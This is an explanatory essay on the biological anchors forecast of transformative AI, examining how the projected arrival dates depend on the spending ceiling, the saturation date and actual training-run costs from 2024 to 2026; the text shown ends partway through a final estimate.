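# How sensitive are the biological anchors arrival dates to the spending ceiling?

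## What does the biological anchors model calculate?

The biological anchors model forecasts the year in which somebody could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra set it out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a four-part draft for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra quantified this as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

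Forecasts of this type go back to the 1990s. Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated how much computing a human brain does, tracked the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI once a computer that could match the brain cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra told Filan that these forecasters underestimated the cost of finding the right program once you own a computer that could run it. Machine learning finds the program through training, a long process of trial, error and adjustment that takes far more computation than running the trained model for a while afterwards. Cotra's model is meant to estimate the cost of that training.

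Cotra imagines a single trained model, something like OpenAI's GPT-3 but much more capable, that would transform the economy if people ran many copies of it. She asks when a developer could pay for the final training run, which produces the finished model, excluding the cost of experiments, salaries and failed runs. This question is narrower than when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. She measures the computation used in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The quantities are so large that forecasters write them in shorthand (1e28 is a 1 followed by 28 zeros) and compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten.

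### Requirement and budget

For any year Y the calculation compares two amounts of computation. The requirement is the FLOP needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms, reduced by whatever algorithmic progress has happened by Y. Affordable compute is the money available for one final training run multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys in Y. The arrival date is the first year in which affordable compute covers the requirement. Since nobody knows the requirement, Cotra gives it a probability distribution, and the forecast comes out as a probability too:

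P(arrival by Y) = P( R ÷ A(Y) ≤ S(Y) × H(Y) )

Here R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, A(Y) is the factor by which better algorithms have cut it, S(Y) is the spending on the largest run in dollars, and H(Y) is FLOP per dollar. For 2025, Cotra tentatively assumed 4e17 FLOP per dollar and a largest run of $1 billion, which gives 4e26 FLOP. The model's probability for 2025 is the share of the requirements distribution at or below 4e26 FLOP after five years of algorithmic progress have lowered the requirements, and that share is small.

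### Six guesses at the requirement

Most of the draft is about R. Cotra uses the human brain as a reference point because it is the one working example of general intelligence, but "the computation it took to train the brain" could mean several very different things. She settles on six interpretations, called anchors, and gives each a weight.

Three of them start from how much computation the brain does per second. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated this at the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP, reasoning that each synapse fires roughly once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. Cotra multiplies this by ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (she compares cameras with eyes), although a transformative model could also get by without some of what a brain does. The resulting model runs at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second,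 which is the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. Based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing neural networks, such a model would have around 3e14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Training cost then follows from a product:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

The number of data points grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of parameters, and is about 1e13 for a model of this size. The middle term is what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before it gets a useful signal about whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives a signal within about a second. A game of StarCraft gives one after ten minutes, and an animal scored on whether it reproduces may wait years. Cotra names the horizon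 as her biggest source of uncertainty and splits it into three bands of three orders of magnitude each. The short band runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium band from there to about a week and a half, and the long band from there to about 32 years. For the short band, the product of the central values is 1e16 × 32 × 1e13, or about 3e30 FLOP. Cotra multiplies whole distributions instead of central values and gets a median nearer 1e31.

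The genome anchor still assumes a model that takes about as much computation to run as a human brain, and a horizon of one to 32 years, but it reduces the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5e8. The intuition is that evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar.

The other two anchors count total computation directly, without estimating the size of the model. The lifetime anchor starts from the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs on its way to adulthood, running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (roughly 32 years). Cotra raises this by three OOM to allow for the inefficiency of 2020 methods, and by about one more for a reason explained below. The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by every ancestor back to the first tiny creatures with neurons. She estimates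 that together they performed about 3e24 FLOP per second over 1.2 billion years, or about 4e16 seconds, which gives a total of around 1e41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Algorithmic ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 3 years | 3 OOM |
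| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 2 years | 5 OOM |
| None of the six suffices | 10% | – | – | – |

The highest and lowest anchor medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and each anchor has a wide distribution around its median. Cotra told Filan that the combined requirements distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

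Cotra presents the weights as judgement calls. She treats the long-horizon anchor as a naive default, since it assumes ordinary networks, ordinary scaling and no shortcuts, and she puts 80% on that anchor or one requiring less compute being enough. She gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because shortcuts seem likely to exist, such as human feedback along the way, tasks broken into pieces, and skills learned on short tasks that carry over to long ones. She gives the lifetime anchor little weight because machine learning systems have needed many more examples than people do to learn a comparable task. She also reduces the weight on the genome anchor because nobody builds networks with so few parameters and so much computation per parameter.

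Critics of the draft have mostly attacked these weights. When Cotra weighted all six anchors equally, the median stayed roughly the same, but she conceded to Filan that the probabilities for the first five or ten years changed quite a lot. The table uses Cotra's figures, which differ slightly from those in a 2022 visual explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The explainer gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's text, and its medians for those two anchors differ from hers by an order of magnitude.

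Cotra reduces the probability at the low end of the distribution because, she reasons, if TAI took very little compute to train, some company would already have trained it. Her reference point is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, which took about 1e23 FLOP and $1 million to train. She sets the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to roughly zero, discounts values between 1e23 and 1e27 on a sliding scale, and leaves higher values unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, raising its median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other four anchors barely changed. Budgets in the 2020s can only pay for requirements at the low end, so the adjustment lowers near-term probabilities in particular.

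Cotra assigns 10% to the case in which even rerunning evolution's computation would not be enough. She could imagine someone defending 25%, though not 50%. She assumes, conservatively by her own description, that in this case TAI does not come this century, so the cumulative probability can never pass 90%, however much anyone spends.

### Algorithms, hardware and money

Three things change from year to year, and all three push towards affordability.

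Better algorithms lower the requirement, at the pace and up to the limit given in the last two columns of the table. The medium-horizon requirement halves every two years, so it reaches its limit of a three-OOM reduction in twenty years, by 2040. The short-horizon anchor reaches its limit at about the same time, because its requirement falls more slowly but its limit is smaller. In Cotra's version, the curves flatten gradually as they approach the limit, so they reach it later and less abruptly than this arithmetic implies.

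In the model, hardware provides 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, and this figure doubles every 2.5 years up to a maximum of 1e24. The maximum is more than six orders of magnitude above the 2025 level, so even at that rate hardware would not reach it until the late 2070s.

Spending is the third moving part. It climbs from its 2025 level until it meets a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

If hardware prices and algorithms both improve at full pace, with a hard stop at the algorithmic ceiling, a training run that meets the median medium-horizon requirement would cost about $13 quadrillion in 2025, $26 trillion in 2035, $290 billion in 2045 and $18 billion in 2055. The cost falls by a factor of about 500 between 2025 and 2035, but only 16 between 2045 and 2055, because algorithms have stopped improving by then and only cheaper hardware lowers the cost. For the harder case of training a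 brain-sized model on tasks that take days to months, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, put the 2021 price at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

Whether $290 billion is affordable in 2045 depends entirely on the spending input. Hardware and algorithms determine the price, and the spending path determines the year someone pays it.

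### The published forecast

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives a probability of about 8% that the computation for TAI is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. (Epoch AI gives 47% for 2050.) The probability reaches 10% in about 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded 2052 to 2050 and gave that as her median for TAI itself.

In 2022 she moved her personal median to about 2040. By 2026, according to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and most of the dates under discussion fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The same essay credits the model with anticipating the AI boom and the value of scale, so the bad headline date is not enough reason to reject the model's structure, though it does raise the question of which inputs were wrong.

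### Affordable does not mean built

In the model, 2052 is the year when training TAI becomes affordable. Estimating when TAI will arrive takes a further judgement, and that estimate could be too early or too late.

TAI could come later than the model's date because developers need more than computation. They also need data, and training environments in which an AI can practise. Karnofsky thinks this may be the most important gap, because finding a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at a task like scientific research could prove prohibitively difficult. Regulation could also delay TAI. In the interview, Filan raised the possibility that the training run itself might take decades of calendar time, even after a developer could afford it. Cotra answered that developers can process much of the data in parallel. She thought this would probably work for the low and middle anchors but was unsure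 about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons.

Transformative AI could also arrive sooner than the model projects. The model estimates the cost of one brute-force route, a single enormous training run, and a cheaper route would get there earlier. Several specialised systems might together do the work of the single large one, or programmers might write by hand some of what a system would otherwise have to learn in training. Karnofsky adds that AI well short of transformative could still earn a lot of money and help make computation cheaper, which would bring the large run forward. This feedback would change the model's spending and hardware inputs, which Cotra had projected as simple trends.

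The balance between the two kinds of error probably shifts with time. Over a few years, there is little chance that anyone will find a cheaper way to build transformative AI, while missing data or an awkward bottleneck could easily cause a delay that long, so the early probabilities look too high. Over many decades, the balance reverses and the probabilities look too low. Karnofsky reports this as the draft's own assessment, along with the view that the model is most useful between these extremes. He himself leans towards thinking the model is too conservative overall. Cotra guessed that the two kinds of error roughly cancel at the median, which is why 2052 could simply be rounded to 2050.

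### Where the uncertainty sits

Of the four terms in the inequality, only R is a distribution. Algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending each follow a single projected path, so affordable compute in any given year is one number. The 8% for 2030 is therefore the share of the requirements distribution that will be affordable by then if spending, prices and algorithms follow exactly these paths. It does not allow for a developer who spends five times as much as Cotra expected, or a fifth as much. She published separate conservative and aggressive versions of the spreadsheet for readers who wanted other inputs, but her doubts about spending do not widen the best-guess curve.

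A tenfold error in spending is one order of magnitude (OOM), which is small next to the 22 OOM over which the compute requirement might lie. If the 90% that the anchors share were spread evenly over that range, one more OOM of affordable compute would add about four percentage points to the probability in any year. This is only a rough guide, because the real distribution has more probability in the middle than at the ends. Four points would hardly change the 46% for 2050, but they would be half of the 8% for 2030.

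## When does the spending ceiling start to bind?

With Cotra's inputs, spending on the largest training run reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP in about 2042 or about 2047, depending on which of two published growth rates one uses. Before that year, called the saturation date, the budget in the model depends on the starting level of spending and its growth rate, and the ceiling has little effect.

Four inputs produce the spending path, all in 2020 dollars:

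- The largest final training run costs $1 billion in 2025.
- That cost then doubles every 2 or 2.5 years.
- It cannot exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.
- That economy grows by 3% a year after inflation, roughly the US average of recent decades.

The sources disagree about how long spending takes to double. Epoch AI gives two years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, lists Cotra's figure as 2.5 years. But it also quotes Cotra's calculation of a doubling time of "about two years", so both numbers seem to come from her. Cotra expected spending of $100 billion in 2040. Reaching that from $1 billion in 2025 takes 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.26 years, about midway between the two figures. Each date below therefore has two versions, one for each doubling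 time.

### From $1 million to $100 billion

Cotra started from the $1 million cost of training AlphaStar. She guessed that companies had already paid $2 million to $8 million for unpublished training runs, and thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Growing from $1 million to $1 billion takes ten doublings, or one every six months over five years. Cotra considered this consistent with the recent pace and with what a company like Google could afford. She thought excitement about deep learning was already strong enough for several companies to pay for runs of a few hundred million dollars, even if the runs brought in little revenue.

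For 2040, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it had already paid for a $1 billion training run and saw a chance to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth around ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that by about 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project.

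Only part of that money would pay for the final training run. Cotra estimated that in 2020 a project's all-in cost was 10 to 100 times the cost of its final run, and that this ratio would fall to between 2 and 10. She therefore settled on $100 billion for the final run in 2040. That is a fairly generous reading of her numbers, because if the all-in cost is five times the final run, the project costs $500 billion, which is near the limit of what cash and borrowing could have supplied at 2019 valuations.

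The figure also depends on how much a company expects to gain from training a larger model. A company that doubted that such a model would transform the economy would have little reason to borrow half its market value to train one.

### Where the 1% comes from

Cotra based the ceiling on government megaprojects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP in total, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. She took this to mean that a government could spend around 0.75% of GDP a year for some four years. She then raised it to 1% a year for five years, because transformative AI would probably be worth more, economically and strategically, than either project. The last step is to divide by an all-in cost of five times the final run:

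1% of GDP a year × 5 years = 5% of one year's GDP for the whole project

5% ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP for the final training run

A country that reached the ceiling would spend 1% of a year's GDP on a single run and five times that on the whole project. Spread over five years, the project would also cost 1% of GDP a year. The two percentages match only because the project's length in years equals the ratio of its cost to the run's.

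Without the upward adjustment, the same calculation gives 0.6%. Using Apollo alone gives about 0.7%, and using the Manhattan Project alone gives about 0.34%. The all-in ratio makes a larger difference. Cotra's range for it is 2 to 10, so a project costing 5% of GDP implies a ceiling between 0.5% and 2.5%.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) starts from the same two megaprojects but arrives at lower figures. Scaled to 2020 GDP, the Manhattan Project and Apollo would have annual budgets of about $60 billion and $140 billion. The paper assumes that an AI megaproject would split its money among a few large runs each year, at $10 billion to $100 billion per run. Cotra's ceiling in 2020 would have been $210 billion. Most of the gap arises because Cotra's arithmetic puts a full year of the project's money into one run instead of several. The paper isn't an independent check, because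 it relies heavily on Cotra's data.

The same estimate allows for the largest training runs costing only about $1 billion, if AI becomes an expensive experimental science but not a matter of national rivalry. For comparison, a Mars lander costs $1 billion to $3 billion, and the Large Hadron Collider costs $1 billion a year to run.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national AI project would cost a smaller share of US GDP each year than NASA did during Apollo. Such a project would fit within the 1% of GDP a year that Cotra assumed.

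Some forecasters in the tournament doubted that GDP and past megaprojects were the right guide. Hadshar reports one argument that AI could set off explosive economic growth, which would allow almost unlimited spending on the largest run. The model leaves this out because it assumes the economy grows at 3% throughout. Another argument was that developers avoid training runs longer than a few months. Only so much hardware can work on one run in parallel, so limiting a run's length might also limit its cost, however much money is available.

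### Working out the saturation date

We can calculate the date by hand using a simplified reconstruction in which spending grows at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the ceiling, at 1% of GDP, was about $210 billion. If GDP grows 3% a year, the ceiling rises to $243 billion by 2025, when the largest run costs $1 billion. Spending must then grow 243-fold, plus enough to match GDP growth after 2025, to reach the ceiling.

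If D is the doubling time and t is the number of years after 2025, spending meets the ceiling when (in billions of dollars):

2^(t/D) = 243 × 1.03^t

Taking base-10 logarithms and solving for t gives:

t = log 243 ÷ (log 2 ÷ D − log 1.03) = 2.386 ÷ (0.301 ÷ D − 0.0128)

With a 2-year doubling time, the bracketed term is 0.138 and t is 17.3 years, so spending reaches the ceiling in 2042. With a 2.5-year doubling time, the term is 0.108 and t is 22.2 years, which gives 2047. The intermediate doubling time of 2.26 years gives about 2045.

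| Year | Spending, 2-year doubling | Spending, 2.5-year doubling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $243 billion |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $4 billion | $282 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $327 billion |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $64 billion | $379 billion |
| 2045 | $440 billion (at ceiling) | $256 billion | $440 billion |
| 2050 | $510 billion (at ceiling) | $510 billion (at ceiling) | $510 billion |

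In 2030 the ceiling is 50 to 70 times planned spending, and in 2040 it is still two to six times planned spending. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy, which doubles every 23 years at 3% annual growth.

The saturation date is not very sensitive to the ceiling, because spending grows much faster than GDP. A ceiling of 2% postpones saturation by 2.2 years with the faster doubling time and 2.8 years with the slower one, and a ceiling of 0.5% brings it forward by the same amounts. If the economy grows at 2% instead of 3%, the date moves by a year or less. The half-year disagreement about the doubling time moves the date by five years.

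Cotra's assumption about what happens after 2025 matters even more. Epoch AI explains that she expected spending to grow rapidly from 2020 to 2025 and more slowly afterwards. If spending had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached 1% of GDP in early 2029.

### Changing the ceiling or changing the path

In the reconstruction, the budget S(Y) is whichever is smaller, the ceiling or the amount spending would have reached without one:

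S(Y) = min( path in year Y, ceiling in year Y )

The spending path is below the ceiling in both 2030 and 2040, so raising the ceiling adds no spending in either year and cannot change either probability. This is true whether the ceiling is 2% or 10% of GDP.

Spending reaches the ceiling before 2052, Cotra's median arrival date, so a higher ceiling would increase that year's budget. With a 2.5-year doubling time and no ceiling, spending would reach about $1.8 trillion in 2052, or 3.3% of GDP. Raising the ceiling above that level would not increase the 2052 budget any further. With a 2-year doubling time, uncapped spending would reach an implausible 21% of GDP.

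Lowering the ceiling reduces spending in a given year only if the new ceiling is below the spending path for that year. In 2030, the ceiling would have to be below about 0.02% of GDP, or 0.014% with the slower doubling time, which is far below any ceiling based on the megaprojects. In 2040, the thresholds are 0.48% and 0.17%, which are much easier to defend. A ceiling of 0.34%, based on the Manhattan Project alone, would cut 2040 spending from $181 billion to $129 billion on the faster path but leave the slower path's $64 billion unchanged.

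Some versions of the model do set the ceiling that low. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* sets it at $1 billion in one scenario and $100 billion in another. On Cotra's path, the $1 billion ceiling would keep the largest run at its 2025 cost indefinitely, so spending in 2030 would be $1 billion instead of $4 billion to $6 billion. The $100 billion ceiling would start to bind in 2038 or 2042. The author argues that, given the cost of capital, nobody is likely to spend more than $100 billion unless human-level AI has arrived or is about to. Cotra's figure for 2040 assumes a company that sees such a prospect, so the two views may be closer than they appear.

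Faster growth in spending would raise the budget in every year until it reaches the ceiling, including the near term. To reach the ceiling by 2040, spending would have to double every 21 months, which is only slightly faster than the 2-year doubling time. To reach it by 2030, spending would have to double about every seven months. A higher starting point has a similar effect. If the largest run in 2025 cost $2 billion, the budget would be twice as large in every later year until saturation.

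Spending data from 2024 to 2026 can therefore correct the starting level and the doubling time, but they provide little evidence about whether 1% is the right ceiling. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Cotra's growth rate for spending as pretty close.

### A ceiling that acts gradually

Cotra's own curve probably levels off more gradually. She generally models inputs that change over time as logistic curves in the logarithm, so they grow at a roughly constant percentage rate at first and slow down as they approach a maximum. Her spreadsheet gives the doubling time "at start of period (2025)", and Hadshar describes a doubling time that lengthens as spending approaches 1% of GDP. On such a curve, the ceiling holds spending back somewhat before the saturation date, and raising it would add some spending even in 2040.

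A simple curve of this type gives a sense of how much. Spending in 2025 is 2.386 OOM below the ceiling. Call this distance K, and let g be the initial growth of spending as a share of GDP, which is 0.138 OOM a year with a 2-year doubling time and 0.108 with 2.5 years. After t years the share has risen by

K × tanh( g × t ÷ K ) OOM

where tanh is a function that rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1.

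For 2030 this gives $5.4 billion instead of $5.7 billion on the faster path, and $3.9 billion instead of $4 billion on the slower one. By 2040 the difference is large, with $73 billion instead of $181 billion on the faster path and $40 billion instead of $64 billion on the slower one. Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 10% of GDP, would add 2% or less to spending in 2030. In 2040 it would raise spending from $73 billion to $108 billion on the faster path and from $40 billion to $49 billion on the slower one. Both 2040 increases are less than a fifth of an order of magnitude.

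So the result for 2030 holds whether spending stops abruptly or slows gradually, while the result for 2040 is only approximate. This curve may also exaggerate the effect, because it puts spending in 2040 well below the $100 billion Cotra argued for. That suggests her own curve bends later or starts out steeper.

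## What was spent from 2024 to 2026, in the model's terms?

In 2020 dollars, the largest final training run cost about $330 million in 2024 and probably near $1 billion in 2026. Cotra's path reaches $1 billion in 2025, so actual spending is about a year behind. The model's spending input is the cost of a single run, which is much smaller than the sums in news reports, such as tens of billions of dollars for one developer's yearly computing or hundreds of billions for the industry's data centres.

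US prices were roughly 20% higher in 2024 than in 2020, 23% higher in 2025 and 27% higher in 2026, so dividing a figure from those years by 1.2, 1.23 or 1.27 respectively converts it to Cotra's 2020 dollars. The correction is about a tenth of an order of magnitude, so an error of a percentage point or two makes no practical difference.

### The largest runs

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024. Epoch AI estimates the cost from the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. Its ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, are 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The number of chips rests partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives:

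63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If the three errors are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the true cost is between $200 million and $750 million, with a central estimate of about $330 million in 2020 dollars. Cotra's spending path doubles every six months up to 2025 and reaches $250 million in 2024, so spending was then on schedule or slightly ahead.

Spending then fell behind. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation for the final run of GPT-5, released in 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5, because a bigger run would have taken time that OpenAI did not want to lose to competitors. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more computation than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 alone isn't enough to determine the figure for 2025, because another developer may have trained something larger that year.

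The longer trend gives a second estimate. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training run in two ways for 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. The first method counts energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. By this method, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million. The second method uses cloud rental prices, which made costs about twice as high and their growth 2.5 times a year. Extending both trends to mid-2025 and mid-2026 gives the ranges below.

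| Year | Largest final run (2020 dollars) | Cotra's path |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.33 billion (GPT-4.5) | $0.25 billion |
| 2025 | $0.25–0.56 billion (trend) | $1 billion |
| 2026 | $0.6–1.4 billion (trend) | $1.3–1.4 billion |

The upper ends suit the model better because they use rental prices, and the price of a run has to match the model's FLOP per dollar. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. At $2.12 an hour, an H100 then delivers between 3e17 and 7e17 FLOP per 2020 dollar, a range that includes Cotra's 4e17 for 2025.

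The largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2020 dollars in early 2026 on the rental trend and in early 2027 on the other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run as early as 2024. The GPT-4.5 estimate reaches $1 billion only if the number of chips, the number of days and the price are all near the top of their ranges.

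The estimate of 2.4 times a year may be out of date, because the data that Cottier and colleagues used end in 2023. A rough update compares GPT-4, at $80 million (twice its hardware-and-energy cost), with GPT-4.5 about two years later. This gives growth of about 2.2 times a year after inflation, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Some evidence suggests a faster rate. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose costs are the hardest to estimate, growth rose to about three times a year. Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. Taking out hardware improvement of 0.14 OOM a year would leave 3.2 times for spending, but that hardware rate ignores gains from lower-precision arithmetic, so 3.2 is too high.

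Growth of 2.4 times a year is therefore a reasonable central value. It is far above what Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, since her doubling times of 2 and 2.5 years are equivalent to growth of 1.41 and 1.32 times a year.

### One developer's compute bill

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Epoch AI assigns $5 billion of that to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Press reports had given $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research cost had been spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The total excludes whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

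The projection for research and training compute in 2025 was about $9 billion. OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron (2026) first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, give much larger figures because they cover much more than compute. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) compares the $34 billion with revenue of $13 billion. About $19 billion of the spending was on research and development, according to 金融界's *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story. That $19 billion includes the hiring of researchers, so it is an upper limit on research compute, not an estimate.

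The figure in circulation for 2026 is even less useful here because it measures cash burn, not compute spending. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) is about money going out minus money coming in, so a company with high revenue could spend an enormous amount on compute and still burn no cash.

Anthropic's securities filings are more helpful because they list computing separately. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the 2026 sum went to research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the share spent on serving customers at less than a third.

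The amended filing of November 2026 added the third quarter, when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. That is close to $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares that fourfold growth with a threefold yearly increase at OpenAI. Both companies' spending has grown faster than spending on final training runs, which has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. This would make sense if a rising share of the money has gone to experiments and serving customers.

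Higher prices account for some of Anthropic's increase in spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that compute costs significantly more under short-term commitments than under multi-year contracts. Half of the quarter's bill therefore bought less computation per dollar than the rest. For a training run on short-term compute, the model's spending input would overstate the FLOP used.

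The same filing discloses $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed but not yet spent, mostly for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) links much of it to data-centre capacity that would replace expensive short-term capacity. Rijo describes the commitments as running over the next two decades. Spread evenly, they come to about $45 billion a year, not much above the third-quarter rate.

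In 2020 dollars, $40 billion is about $31 billion, or 0.13% of the GDP the model assumes for 2026. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers, cancelled every experiment and put a full year of computing at that rate into one training run, the run would have cost an eighth of Cotra's ceiling.

### How large a share is the final run?

Cotra's 1% ceiling depends on the assumption that a whole project costs five times its final run. OpenAI's $7 billion of computing in 2024 was nearly eighteen times the $390 million for GPT-4.5's final run. Excluding the cost of serving users, which isn't part of developing a model, leaves $5 billion, or about thirteen times the final run. That $5 billion also paid for the final runs of other released models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo. Counting all of them, Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training compute,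 a ratio of about ten to one.

Denain and Wu found the same general pattern at two smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their research spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of the compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, so the budgets were 4.4 and 8.1 times the cost of the final runs. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

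A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the data cover three companies and the error bars are wide.

Cottier and colleagues give a much lower ratio. From evidence on GPT-3, BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B, they estimate that the total computation used to develop a model, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final training run. Salaries and equity for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of the four models they examined closely. Adding staff at those shares raises the range to 1.7 to 7.8, and Cotra's ratio of five is well inside it.

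Most of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Cottier and colleagues count only work towards one model, while Denain and Wu count everything a company's researchers ran in a year, including basic research and unreleased models. A government project that started from known methods and aimed at a single run might keep the ratio near five. A company working out how to build transformative AI also has to pay for exploration, so ten is the better guide to its compute costs, and including salaries would raise the ratio further.

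Cotra expected the ratio to fall as runs became more expensive, but OpenAI's seems to have risen in 2025. Its spending on research compute was expected to rise to $9 billion, while the final run of its main model shrank. If no other OpenAI run that year exceeded GPT-4.5, the ratio of research compute to the largest run rose from about 13 to more than 23. The increase may not last beyond that year, since Epoch AI expected a return to larger runs.

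The ratio also gives a check on the 2026 trend estimate. Anthropic spent about $18.9 billion on compute in the first nine months of the year. If 60% of that went to research and training, and final runs took a tenth of that share, as at OpenAI, those runs cost $1.1 billion in total. GPT-4.5 accounted for about four-fifths of OpenAI's final-run spending in 2024. The same proportion would put Anthropic's largest run at $0.9 billion, or $0.7 billion in 2020 dollars, which is towards the low end of the trend range. OpenAI's largest run may have cost more. A round $1 billion is a reasonable starting value for 2026, but it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

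### From industry capital expenditure to one run

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together reported roughly $400 billion of capital expenditure for 2025, about 1.3% of US GDP. Early in 2026 they announced plans to spend around $650 billion, or 2%. Not all of this is for AI (Amazon also builds warehouses), and some of the data centres are outside the United States. Cotra's ceiling applies to spending on a single training run, so these totals are not evidence that training runs are close to the ceiling or past it.

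Capital expenditure buys hardware, and a training run uses up only a small part of that hardware's useful life. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the $40 million cost of the run. Developers could use the same chips for other work afterwards.

For 2026, take the 2% and suppose that the largest buyer accounts for 30% of it, that hardware lasts five years, that 60% of computing goes to research and training, and that the main final run takes a tenth of that:

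2% of GDP × 0.30 = 0.6% (one firm's purchases)

0.6% ÷ 5 = 0.12% (one year of use)

0.12% × 0.60 = 0.072% (research and training)

0.072% × 0.10 = 0.007% (the final run)

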